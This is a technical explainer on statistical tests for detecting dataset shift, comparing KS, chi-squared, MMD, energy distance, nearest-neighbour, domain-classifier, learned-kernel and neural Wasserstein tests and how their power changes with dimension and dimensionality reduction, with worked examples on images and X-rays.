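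| Number of tests | Level of each test | Gap needed | Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Inputs a side for a threshold of 0.192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.192 | 0.49 | 100 |
| 32 | 0.16% | 0.267 | 0.68 | 194 |
| 784 | 0.0064% | 0.322 | 0.83 | 281 |

The data needed to detect a gap of a given size nearly doubles when the number of tests rises from one to 32, but increases by less than half from 32 to 784, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of tests. Reducing an image from 784 pixels to 32 components therefore lowers the data requirement moderately by shrinking the correction for multiple tests. Reduction helps much more if it concentrates a faint change spread over hundreds of pixels in a few components, where the gap is larger.

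With enough data, pixel-by-pixel tests can detect a shift even at the strict threshold needed for 784 tests. Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in MNIST's official training and test sets this way and obtained a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. The researchers chose sixes because another method had pointed to them, which makes the p-value somewhat too low, but it would remain far below the threshold even if multiplied by ten to allow for a choice among ten digits.

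The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the components are related. With 32 copies of one component, the false alarm rate would be 0.16% instead of 5%. Rabanser and colleagues note that less conservative ways of combining p-values usually require assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. A permutation test avoids these assumptions. The analyst takes the largest of the K gaps as a single statistic and shuffles the inputs as before. Each input's K numbers stay together in every shuffle, so the p-value accounts for their correlation. This requires repeating all K tests several hundred times.

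No combination of single-component tests can detect a change that affects only how components vary together. Suppose two components tend to rise together in the source data, but in the target data one tends to rise as the other falls. If each component's own distribution is unchanged, every KS test compares two identical distributions.

### Testing predicted classes

The classifier's hard output is a category, and for categories the standard choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. The analyst lays out a table with two rows, for source and target, and one column for each of the C classes. Each cell holds an observed count O. The expected count E is what the cell would hold if both samples had the same class proportions: the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. The statistic adds up the discrepancies over all cells:

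X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Under the null hypothesis, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

For example, suppose a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 reference X-rays and 30 of 1,000 new ones. The expected counts are 20 flagged and 980 unflagged in each set. The flagged cells contribute 10²/20 each and the unflagged cells 10²/980 each, so X² is 10.2. With one degree of freedom, the 5% threshold is 3.84 and the p-value is about 0.0014, so the test raises an alarm.

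The test assumes independent inputs and reasonably large expected counts, commonly at least five in every cell. With a flagging rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 X-rays would contain only about one flagged case, so the analyst should compute the p-value by permutation instead. The test also does not use the classifier's confidence. If every predicted probability of pneumonia fell from 99% to 60%, the predicted classes and X² would not change.

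### Comparing whole representations with MMD

Gao and colleagues' test for generated text used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Applied to representations, MMD compares all K components at once. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

Here ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between the points, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical points have a similarity of 1, and points many bandwidths apart have a similarity close to 0.

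Let x and x′ be two independent source points, and z and z′ two independent target points. With E for the average over all such pairs, the squared MMD is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(x, z)

If the distributions are the same, a source point is on average as similar to a target point as to another source point, so the terms cancel and MMD is zero. Gretton and colleagues explain that for some kernels, called "characteristic" kernels, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because it cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different shapes.

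The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean over the source distribution and its mean over the target distribution, among all functions in a certain class of smooth functions. The function that achieves this maximum is high where source points are denser and low where target points are denser.

To estimate MMD² from n reference points and m target points, the analyst replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

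MMD²ᵤ = Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (n(n−1)) + Σ_{i≠j} k(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (m(m−1)) − 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) / (nm)

The first two sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the estimate up. The resulting estimate is unbiased, so it can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) presents this formula as the unbiased estimate with the smallest variance.

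In the earlier permutation example, the brightness values were 41, 44, 46 and 49 in one group and 52, 55, 57 and 60 in the other. With σ = 8, the average similarity is 0.85 within each group and 0.42 between groups. The estimate is 0.85 + 0.85 − 2 × 0.42, or about 0.85 when calculated from the unrounded averages. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value that high, so the p-value is 0.029, as before. MMD has no advantage over the difference in means when the groups are well separated in one dimension, but the same calculation also works for lists of 32 numbers and can detect changes in spread, shape or correlation.

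The value σ = 8 in this example is the median of the 28 distances between pairs of images. This choice, called the median rule, avoids two extremes at which the estimate goes to zero whatever the data. As σ approaches zero, every point becomes similar only to itself, and as σ grows without limit, all similarities approach 1. The median may still be a poor choice for a particular shift. If the data form widely separated clusters and the shift is a small movement inside each one, the median distance may be far too large to reveal it. An analyst can instead learn the kernel from data.

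The rule also has several versions. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) defines H as the median squared distance over all pairs in the pooled sample and sets the bandwidth to √(H/2), but notes that others use √H. Rabanser and colleagues' formula divides the squared distance by the unsquared median distance. The units don't cancel, so storing pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would change the outcome of the test. When comparing published MMD results, it helps to check which version each study used.

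Unlike the KS statistic, MMD has a null distribution that depends on the data, so analysts usually get a p-value from a permutation test. Moving inputs between groups does not change the kernel values, so the analyst computes them once and repeats only the averaging for each shuffle. Gretton and colleagues warn that choosing the bandwidth from the tested sample could alter the statistic's large-sample distribution, though they saw little effect in practice. A permutation test avoids this problem if the analyst chooses the bandwidth from the pooled sample, ignoring which group each input came from, because every shuffle then gives the same bandwidth.

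### What the tests cost to run

Most of the computation for dimensionality reduction happens at the start, because PCA and autoencoders are fitted once and are then quick to apply to new inputs. The main difference in running time is between tests that sort or count and tests that compare pairs.

| Test | Applies to | Cost with n inputs a side | Changes in the representation it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
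| KS with Bonferroni | K continuous components | about K × n log n | those that affect only how components vary together |
| Chi-squared | predicted class | about n | those in confidence that leave the class proportions alone |
| MMD, all pairs | whole representation | about K × n² | none, given a Gaussian kernel and enough data |
| MMD, linear-time | whole representation | about K × n | none, but it needs more data |

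With 1,000 inputs a side, the all-pairs version of MMD requires about 2 million similarities, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly. With 10,000 a side, it requires about 200 million, and storing the full matrix at standard precision takes 3.2 gigabytes. Each shuffle also requires summing the similarities again. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues stopped their kernel tests at 1,000 target inputs, but ran the single-component tests on up to 10,000.

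Gretton and colleagues offer an estimate that needs less computing because it uses each input only once. It takes two reference points and two target points, computes their four similarities, moves on to the next four points, and averages the results. The computing time grows in proportion to n, and the calculation can run on a stream of data without storing it. The estimate is noisier because it leaves out most pairs. In experiments, the linear-time test needed far less computing than the all-pairs test to reach a given rate of missed differences on three of four datasets, but it needed much more data. On one of those three, it still missed some differences at the largest sample size.

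The better choice therefore depends on whether data or computing time is scarcer. A hospital with 200 X-rays a week should use every pair, while a web service with millions of requests a day can use each request only once. Low-rank approximations, which replace the full matrix of similarities with a much smaller one, are a compromise between these two approaches. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* did not resolve how such an approximation would affect the threshold for an alarm. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) combines the Nyström method, a low-rank approximation, with a permutation test.

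For large samples, Gretton and colleagues also suggest running a t-test first, which compares only the means, and a more elaborate test if the t-test finds nothing. This saves computing when the shift is simple. But running both tests at the 5% level could bring the combined false alarm rate close to 10%, so the analyst should divide the 5% between them.

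## What does high dimension cost a test, and what does reduction lose?

Extra dimensions reduce a test's power when they add noise without adding signal. Dimensionality reduction can restore that power by discarding noisy coordinates, but it may also discard the shift.

Suppose each coordinate of the source data is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target data, one coordinate has a mean of 0.4 and everything else is the same. The analyst has 200 inputs a side and doesn't know which coordinate has moved. A natural statistic adds up the squared differences between the two samples' means:

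T = (nm / (n + m)) × Σⱼ (x̄ⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²

Here x̄ⱼ and z̄ⱼ are the reference and target means of coordinate j, and the factor in front is 100. If nothing has changed, T follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of coordinates, so its average is d and its standard deviation is √(2d). The shift raises the average by 100 × 0.4² = 16, whatever the value of d.

| Coordinates | Standard deviation of T with no shift | Threshold at the 5% level | Power |
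|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 46.2 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 1,074.7 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 coordinates, random variation in the 999 unshifted ones swamps the increase of 16. Restoring the power to 0.98 would take about 2,200 inputs in each sample.

### Why a good estimate can make a poor test

Kernel tests, such as those based on MMD, can also have this problem, though many researchers believed they avoided it. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, trace the belief partly to a theorem of Gretton and colleagues. Under this theorem, the error in an estimate of MMD² shrinks at the rate 1/√n, with a bound that does not depend on the dimension. The theorem is correct, but it concerns estimation, whereas a test has to distinguish the true value from zero, which gets harder if the true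 value shrinks.

For normal data with variance 1 and a mean shift of length δ, Reddi and colleagues derive an approximation for a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ:

MMD² ≈ δ² / (σ² (1 + 2/σ²)^(d/2 + 1))

With a fixed bandwidth, MMD² falls exponentially as d grows. A bandwidth of √d maximises MMD², and the median rule gives one of the same order. Even at √d, MMD² is only about δ² / (2.7 (d + 2)), so it falls roughly in proportion to 1/d.

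The next table applies the best bandwidth to the example above. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate when nothing has changed.

| Coordinates | True MMD² | Typical error with 200 inputs a side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.0038 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.00092 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.000059 | 0.00016 | 0.36 |

From the first row to the last, the estimate becomes more than 20 times as precise, but the true value shrinks by a factor of about 500. In 1,000 dimensions, the true value is 0.36 of the estimate's standard deviation. The ratio is the same for the chi-squared test, where the increase is 16. For this shift, the kernel test also loses power in high dimension.

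### What counts as a fair comparison

In a simulation, a test's power can rise or fall with dimension, depending on how the shift changes as coordinates are added. Reddi and colleagues compare two ways of extending a mean shift of 1 to more dimensions. The shift can affect one coordinate, giving a target mean of (1, 0, …, 0), or every coordinate, giving (1, 1, …, 1). Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate in their original paper and found that dimension had little effect on power. In a later paper they shifted only one, and power fell quickly as dimension grew. Neither paper justified its choice.

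Reddi and colleagues call a sequence of shifts "fair" if the KL divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension d grows. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over inputs x drawn from p. It measures how much evidence a typical input from p gives for p over q to someone who knows both distributions. When only one coordinate moves, the factors for all the others cancel in p(x)/q(x), so telling the distributions apart is equally easy for that person in any dimension. For normal data with variance 1, the divergence is δ²/2, which is 0.08 in the example for every d. When every coordinate moves, the divergence grows in proportion to d and the task gets easier.

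Their simulations kept the divergence constant and tried a wide range of bandwidths. With normal data and a Gaussian kernel, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth, and the median rule did best. Power also fell with dimension when one coordinate's variance was 4 instead of 1. By their formula, MMD² in this case shrinks in proportion to 1/d² even at a good bandwidth, which is faster than it shrinks for a change in mean.

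They also tried the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, with a Laplace kernel, in which similarity decays exponentially with distance. Power again fell at every bandwidth, but this time bandwidths of d or d² beat the median rule. They attribute this to MMD² falling exponentially under the median rule. However, the kernel in their proof uses the sum of absolute gaps across coordinates, while the median comes from straight-line distances. Sums of absolute gaps grow in proportion to d, so the median of those sums would have given roughly the bandwidth they recommend. The median rule should therefore use the same distance as the kernel.

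Holding divergence constant is a sensible way to compare a test's performance across dimensions, but real shifts may not follow this pattern. A logo in the corner of an X-ray affects a few pixels, while a new scanner may affect all of them. If all 1,000 means in the example moved by 0.4, the average of T would rise by 16,000 and the test would almost never miss the shift. Reddi and colleagues say their work does not completely settle how these tests behave in high dimension.

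### What distance-based tests still see

Besides losing power, kernel tests become selective about the kind of change they detect. The same is true of the energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses distances directly:

energy distance = 2 E‖x − z‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖z − z′‖

Stone (2026) notes in *PTED* that the energy distance is MMD² with the negative distance as its kernel. Given enough data, a test based on it detects any difference between two distributions with finite means, though Stone adds that it may need a large number of inputs.

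Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, worked out what these tests detect when the dimension is large compared with the sample. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum of d squared gaps, one for each coordinate. If the coordinates are only weakly related, the average squared gap is close to its expected value for nearly every pair, so all the distances within a sample are nearly equal. The kernel is a smooth function of that average, and over such a narrow range a smooth function is almost a straight line. The comparison then reduces to expected squared gaps. For a coordinate with variances v and w in the two samples and a difference Δ between its means, these are

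- 2v for two source inputs,
- 2w for two target inputs,
- v + w + Δ² for one of each.

Twice the between-sample term minus the two within-sample terms leaves 2Δ², so the test detects differences in means. The variances cancel in this approximation. But if the average variance differs between the samples, distances within the source and within the target concentrate around different values, and the kernel's curvature between those values makes the statistic positive. Changes in skewness or correlation affect only the small remainder.

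Zhu and Shao prove that the power of these tests approaches 1 as coordinates are added if the average squared difference in means, or the average difference in variance, does not shrink to zero. If the samples grow too, the power is no better than the false alarm rate when the sum of squared differences in means and the net sum of differences in variance are both much smaller than √d / √(nm). With d = 1,000 coordinates and n = m = 200 inputs per sample, √d / √(nm) is 0.158, almost the same as the 0.4² = 0.16 in the example.

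If a scanner sharpens one half of every image and blurs the other, the variance may rise in some pixels and fall by the same total in others, leaving no net change for the test to detect. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) reach the same conclusion about the energy distance in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*. In high dimension, it detects only differences in the means and in the total variance.

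These results are consistent with the guarantee that a Gaussian kernel can detect any difference, because that guarantee applies when the dimension is fixed and the sample grows. In these results, the dimension grows as well.

If distance is measured as the sum of absolute differences across coordinates, the energy distance equals the sum of the energy distances of the separate coordinates. The test then responds to any change in an individual coordinate's distribution, even one that leaves its mean and variance unchanged, but it cannot detect a change confined to how the coordinates vary together. Straight-line distance can detect any change in distribution, so it is the better choice with few coordinates, but the sum of absolute differences is usually better with many coordinates and limited data. Chakraborty and Zhang propose a compromise, a distance that preserves differences in the joint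 distributions of small groups of coordinates. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to the dimension.

These results may be too pessimistic for images and text, whose coordinates are strongly related. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, estimates that one set of 384-dimensional text embeddings lies near a curved surface of about eight dimensions. The surface bends so much that capturing 90% of the variance takes 160 straight directions. Distances in such data vary much more than they would among 384 independent coordinates, and the straight-line approximation is worse.

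### Matching the bandwidth to the change

In an unreviewed preprint, Kaleche, an independent researcher, examines how fine a change a statistic can detect. Kaleche starts with monitors based on moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. A mean is a moment of order 1 and a covariance is a moment of order 2. A monitor that tracks only means and covariances can miss an obvious change. For example, a ring of radius 1 and a filled disk of radius √2, each with its points spread evenly, have the same mean and covariance. They differ in their fourth-order moments, and Mardia's kurtosis, a standard fourth-order measure, is 4 for the ring and 5.33 for the disk.

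For finer changes, Kaleche proves a lower bound. With data scaled to lie between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, suppose a feature of radius ε, such as a small clump, contains a fraction f of the data. To tell its presence from its absence, a test built from moments needs moments of order at least

N = ln(1/f) / (2ε)

For a clump of radius 0.1 that holds 5% of the data, the bound is a moment order of 15, far above the orders of means (1) and covariances (2). Reaching the bound does not guarantee detection. Kaleche constructs a thick ring whose moments match those of a filled disk through order 4, even though the bound for the ring's hole is only about 3.8.

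The bound does not apply to kernel tests, which aren't polynomials, but the reasoning behind it may still help in choosing their bandwidth. In the numerical work, the functions that picked out a feature most efficiently were Gaussian bumps about as wide as the feature. The Gaussian kernel is built from such bumps, so its bandwidth should probably be close to the size of the change.

To test the rule, Kaleche took windows of 200 text embeddings, reduced them with PCA, replaced a small fraction of each window with a clump of known radius, and tried 24 bandwidths. Over 26 usable runs, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to the clump's radius was 1.12. The middle half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52, and the full range was 0.65 to 4.07. In the most variable setting, performance had two nearly equal peaks, one near the clump's radius and one near the median distance between points,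 and which one was higher varied by chance.

The choice of bandwidth can greatly affect how well MMD detects a shift. In another experiment, Kaleche made the embeddings less varied, then stretched and moved them to restore their exact mean and covariance. With the bandwidth set by the median rule, MMD separated altered from unaltered windows with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a quarter of that bandwidth or less, the score was 1.00.

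The median rule succeeded in Reddi and colleagues' simulations with normal data, but the shift there was on a larger scale. Moving the mean of a coordinate moves the whole cloud of points, so a bandwidth as wide as the cloud works well. Detecting a clump inside the cloud requires a narrower one.

Analysts rarely know the size of a change in advance, so Kaleche estimated it from the data. The estimate was 1.6 to 3 times too large, and halving it gave a score of at least 0.95 in the two settings tried. Kaleche acknowledges that this worked partly because two errors offset each other. Until other researchers repeat the experiments on natural shifts, the rule is better treated as a reason to try several bandwidths, with a correction for the extra tests, than as a formula for choosing one.

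### Adding up evidence or taking the largest piece

The chi-squared statistic in the example adds evidence from every coordinate. An alternative is to test each coordinate separately and let the strongest result decide, as the KS test with a Bonferroni correction does. Which is better depends on how widely the shift is spread. For 1,000 coordinates and 200 inputs a side:

| Shift in the means | Power of the sum | Power of the largest single difference |
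|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in one coordinate | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 in every coordinate | above 0.99 | 0.17 |

Zhang and Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics*, build both kinds of test from ranks, so that they can detect changes in spread or shape as well as in the mean. They also combine the two p-values, for analysts who don't know how many coordinates a shift will affect. The largest-difference test can detect a shift in a single coordinate if the gap between its two distributions is of order √(log d / n), which grows as slowly with the number of coordinates as the threshold of the KS test with a Bonferroni correction. Like the KS test, these tests are not guaranteed to detect a change confined to correlations.

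In a nearest-neighbour test, the analyst pools the samples, finds each input's nearest neighbour, and counts the source inputs whose neighbour is also from the source and the target inputs whose neighbour is also from the target. Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, studies a test that uses both the sum of these counts and the difference between them, for normal data and samples of equal size. If the target sample has moved, both counts rise by the same amount on average, so only the sum helps to detect the change.

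A change in spread is more subtle because, in higher dimensions, inputs near the centre tend to be the nearest neighbours of everything else, including inputs from the wider sample. The tighter sample therefore gains arrows and the wider one loses them, so the sum of the two counts barely changes and the signal is in their difference. In one dimension it's the other way round. The classical version of the test counts only arrows between samples. When the samples are equal in size, this is equivalent to using the sum, so it can miss a change in spread that the difference would reveal.

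Chen also finds that the smallest detectable change in spread is much smaller in the higher-dimensional setting than in one dimension, because the spread changes in every coordinate and each extra dimension therefore adds signal, unlike in Reddi and colleagues' fair comparisons. However, the dimension in Chen's setting grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. At the ratio in Chen's numerical example, 10,000 inputs would correspond to about two dimensions.

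Some newer tests use optimal transport, which pairs the points in two sets so that partners are as close as possible overall. One of them, the rank energy test, pairs each input with one of a set of points spread evenly over a cube, treats that point as the input's rank, and computes the energy distance between the two samples' ranks. Ghosh, Sherkar and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional two-sample testing*, tried it with 20 inputs per sample in up to 2,048 dimensions. When every coordinate's mean moved by 0.5, power fell rapidly as the dimension grew, and when every variance doubled, power stayed near 5% throughout. Someone who knew both distributions would find either shift easier to detect as the dimension grew, so the low power is due to the test. In high dimension, all pairings are almost equally close overall, so the one the test chooses is nearly random and the ranks carry almost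 no information.

Ghosh and colleagues' replacement pools the two samples and pairs each input with another so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. The test signals a shift if few pairs contain one input from each sample. This version is better at detecting shifts that noticeably change the average mean or variance across the coordinates. A variant that measures distance by summing the absolute differences between coordinates can also detect changes in the shape of individual coordinates' distributions when their means and variances match.

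### What a reduction throws away

Reducing the data before testing can raise or lower the power in the first example. All the figures below are for the chi-squared test with 200 inputs on each side and 1,000 coordinates before reduction.

| What the test uses | KL divergence that remains | Power |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 coordinates | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| A random projection to 32 numbers | about 0.0026 | 0.06 |
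| 32 coordinates, including the shifted one | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| The shifted coordinate alone | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 32 coordinates, without the shifted one | 0 | 0.05 |

A reduction cannot increase the KL divergence. It helps a test only if it removes a larger share of the noise than of the shift. The random projection in the table uses 32 directions at right angles to each other, chosen without regard to the data, and keeps on average 32/1,000 of the shift's squared length. The noise, √(2d), falls only from 44.7 to 8. In general, projecting D independent coordinates with equal variance to K random directions multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by √(K/D), here 0.18. Spreading the same shift over more coordinates would not help, because a random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. The sparse random projection that Rabanser and colleagues used is riskier for a shift in one coordinate,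 because with D = 1,000 and K = 32 there is a 36% chance that none of the outputs uses that coordinate.

Reducing the data to fewer dimensions therefore restores a test's power only if it keeps the directions in which the data have shifted. Methods fitted only to source data choose directions by other criteria.

PCA chooses directions by variance alone. Suppose each X-ray is described by two independent numbers: its overall brightness, with a standard deviation of 10, and the average difference between odd and even rows of pixels, with a standard deviation of 0.1. PCA with one component keeps the brightness. If a faulty sensor then adds 0.5 to the row difference, every image has a faint stripe pattern. This is a shift of five standard deviations, enough to tell from the row difference whether nearly any image was taken before or after the fault. But the brightness has not changed, so a test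 on the first component raises an alarm no more often than if the sensor were working. The stripes would show up in the reconstruction error, the part of the image that PCA leaves out, so that error is worth testing too.

Tests on a classifier's outputs miss different kinds of shift. For example, a pneumonia classifier might base its probability on the average haziness of the two lungs. In the source data, each patient's lungs are equally hazy, say 0.4 and 0.4. In the target data, all the haze is in one lung, so the same patient would have 0.8 and 0. The average is still 0.4, so neither the soft nor the hard outputs change. If haze in one lung usually comes from a different disease, the classifier will now be wrong about many patients. Lipton and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because the images within each diagnosis have changed.

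A test on the difference between the two lungs would detect this shift immediately, and PCA might retain that difference if it varied enough in the source data. Testing several representations covers more possible changes but requires a correction for multiple testing.

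## Can a detector learn where to look for a difference?

PCA, random projections and the deployed classifier all reduce the dimension of the inputs without using the target data, so whether they preserve a shift depends partly on luck. An analyst can instead search both samples for a difference. But a wide enough search will find a difference between any two samples, even two from the same distribution. Sample splitting solves this problem. The analyst searches one part of the data for a promising difference, then tests only that difference on the rest.

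### Training a classifier to tell source from target

The best-known test of this kind uses a domain classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps for two samples of equal size:

1. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1.
2. Shuffle all the inputs together and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
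4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be by chance.

The labels in step 1 are free, because they record only which sample an input came from.

If the two distributions are equal, the classifier is right about each test input with probability 1/2, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. With 100 test inputs, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equality if at least 61 answers, or at most 39, are correct. The p-value is 0.035 for 61 correct answers and 0.057 for 60. With 10,000 test inputs, 5,099 correct answers (about 51%) are enough. A real shift should push accuracy above 50%, so a one-sided test makes more sense, and it requires only 59 correct answers out of 100.

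Chance accuracy is 50% only when the samples are equal in size. If 90% of the test inputs come from the source, a classifier that always predicts "source" is right 90% of the time. The analyst can then get a p-value by shuffling the labels of the test inputs, without retraining the classifier.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the power of the one-sided test:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

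Here n is the total number of test inputs from both samples, ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. Reaching 80% power takes about 150 test inputs if the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, about 620 if it is 55%, and about 15,500 if it is 51%.

The formula shows why choosing a classifier involves a trade-off. A flexible classifier can find subtler patterns, which raises ε, but it needs more training data, which lowers n.

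### What the split costs

The earlier example had 1,000 independent coordinates and 200 inputs in each sample, and the mean of one unknown coordinate had shifted by 0.4. Suppose the analyst uses half the data to find the coordinate with the largest difference in means, then tests that coordinate on the other half. The analyst picks the shifted coordinate only about 28% of the time, because one of the 999 others usually has a larger difference by chance. When the analyst does pick it, the test has a power of 0.81.

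| Method | Inputs a side in the final test | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences over all coordinates | 200 | 0.10 |
| Search half the data, test on the other half | 100 | 0.26 |
| Test every coordinate, with a Bonferroni correction | 200 | 0.50 |
| Test the right coordinate, known in advance | 200 | 0.98 |

Searching for a difference and then testing it works better than summing the differences across all coordinates, but worse than testing every coordinate on all the data. The Bonferroni correction reduces power so little that an analyst who can list the candidate differences should usually test them all. Learning where to look is more useful when the list would be too long, for instance when the shift is in some unknown combination of pixels.

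### Learning a kernel

A test on accuracy also discards information about how confident the classifier is. If the classifier in the example has found the right coordinate, its accuracy is about 58%, and the one-sided test with 100 test inputs from each sample has a power of 0.73. A test comparing the average value of that coordinate in the two samples would have a power of 0.88.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that both tests are closely related to MMD. If the kernel is 1/4 when the classifier assigns both inputs to the source and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 1/2. If the kernel is the product of the two inputs' scores, MMD equals the difference between the average scores. They then ask whether a neural network can learn a better kernel than either of these.

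A Gaussian kernel treats all regions of the data alike, which is a handicap when the shift varies from place to place. One of their artificial datasets has nine clusters, with the same centres in both samples. The source clusters are round, while each target cluster stretches in its own direction. No single bandwidth suits all nine. Their deep kernel is

k(a, b) = [(1 − c) g(φ(a), φ(b)) + c] h(a, b)

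where φ is a neural network that turns an input into a list of features, g is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and h is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. The small constant c, between 0 and 1, keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly, so with enough data the test can still detect any difference.

Training looks for the kernel with the highest ratio of signal to noise:

J = MMD² / σ

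Here σ/√n is approximately the standard deviation of the estimate of MMD² when the distributions differ and there are n inputs from each. For large n, the test's power is roughly Φ(√n J), ignoring a term subtracted from √n J that shrinks as n grows. Doubling J therefore raises the power about as much as collecting four times as much data. Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake, because multiplying the kernel by ten also multiplies MMD² by ten without changing the test.

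The final test needs fresh data because training raises J partly by fitting chance patterns in the training sample. In the 1,000-coordinate example, an analyst who picked the largest difference and tested it at the 5% level on the same data would get a false alarm almost every time. Shuffling the same data does not help if the kernel stays fixed, because training fitted the kernel to the real division of the data, not the shuffled ones. Retraining the kernel for every shuffle would be valid but would mean training hundreds of networks. Liu and colleagues instead train on one part of the data and run an ordinary permutation test on the other.

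They tried this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later set of photographs that other researchers had collected to match the first. Image classifiers are noticeably less accurate on the newer set, but its creators had found no significant difference between the images using a test much like the domain classifier's. With 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing, the deep kernel detected a difference 74% of the time, compared with 45% for a test based on a domain classifier's accuracy and 32% for a Gaussian kernel with a trained bandwidth.

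The training criterion accounts for much of the gain. Averaged over four other datasets, the deep kernel's power was 0.60 when the network was trained with the usual classification objective, 0.65 when it was trained to maximise MMD alone, and 0.76 when it was trained to maximise J. On particle-physics data with only four variables, the deep kernel had little advantage over a Gaussian kernel, with average power of 0.58 against 0.56. All the competing tests also had training data, so these experiments do not show whether a learned kernel beats a fixed one that can use the whole sample.

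### The neural Wasserstein test

Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, designed a test for data with hundreds of coordinates, on the assumption that two distributions usually differ in some low-dimensional view of the data. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The procedure is:

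1. Split both samples in half.
2. On the first half, find the k directions along which the two samples are furthest apart in Wasserstein distance. A penalty favours directions that use few coordinates.
3. Still on the first half, train a network on the projected data so that its average output differs as much as possible between source and target. A limit on the network's steepness stops it from simply scaling up its outputs.
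4. On the second half, divide the difference in average output by its standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for nine combinations of k and the penalty, remove the correlation between the nine results, and take the largest in absolute value.

If nothing has changed, that maximum behaves approximately like the largest absolute value among nine independent standard normal draws. The 5% threshold is therefore about 2.77, compared with 1.96 for a single result, and the analyst can skip the shuffling. However, the false alarm rate is only approximately right in finite samples, whereas a permutation test guarantees it.

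Hu and Lin simulated four kinds of shift with 250 inputs in each sample. The table gives the power in 500 dimensions. The kernel Fisher discriminant test also splits the data and learns a single function that separates the samples.

| What changes | Neural Wasserstein | Kernel Fisher discriminant | Deep kernel | Gaussian MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means, mostly of one coordinate | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
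| Variances, mostly of one coordinate | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Shape of five coordinates, with the same means and variances | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Correlations among 60 coordinates | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With 60 dimensions, ordinary MMD had a power above 0.9 for all four shifts, and it did as well as the neural test for the change in means. Its power collapsed in 500 dimensions, which fits Zhu and Shao's result that distance-based tests detect only differences in means and total variance in high dimensions. The deep kernel's power also collapsed, which is more surprising because it had worked on images with 3,072 numbers each. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues had about eight times as much data and used a convolutional network, which suits the structure of images, while the simulated coordinates have no such structure.

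The first two rows are weaker evidence for a neural network than they appear, because the main comparison included no tests on single coordinates. In the first row, the leading coordinate's mean moves by 0.64 standard deviations, and a t-test on each coordinate with a Bonferroni correction would detect that more than 99% of the time. In the second, the leading coordinate's variance rises more than sevenfold, which a test on single coordinates would also detect. The last row is better evidence for learning, because no such test could detect a change confined to correlations, but the Fisher discriminant did almost as well as the neural network.

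Hu and Lin also compared DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, in 207 genes between 511 lower-grade brain tumours and 150 glioblastomas. Their test gave a p-value below 0.001. The average levels of many genes clearly differ between the two groups, so this result is little evidence of the test's sensitivity.

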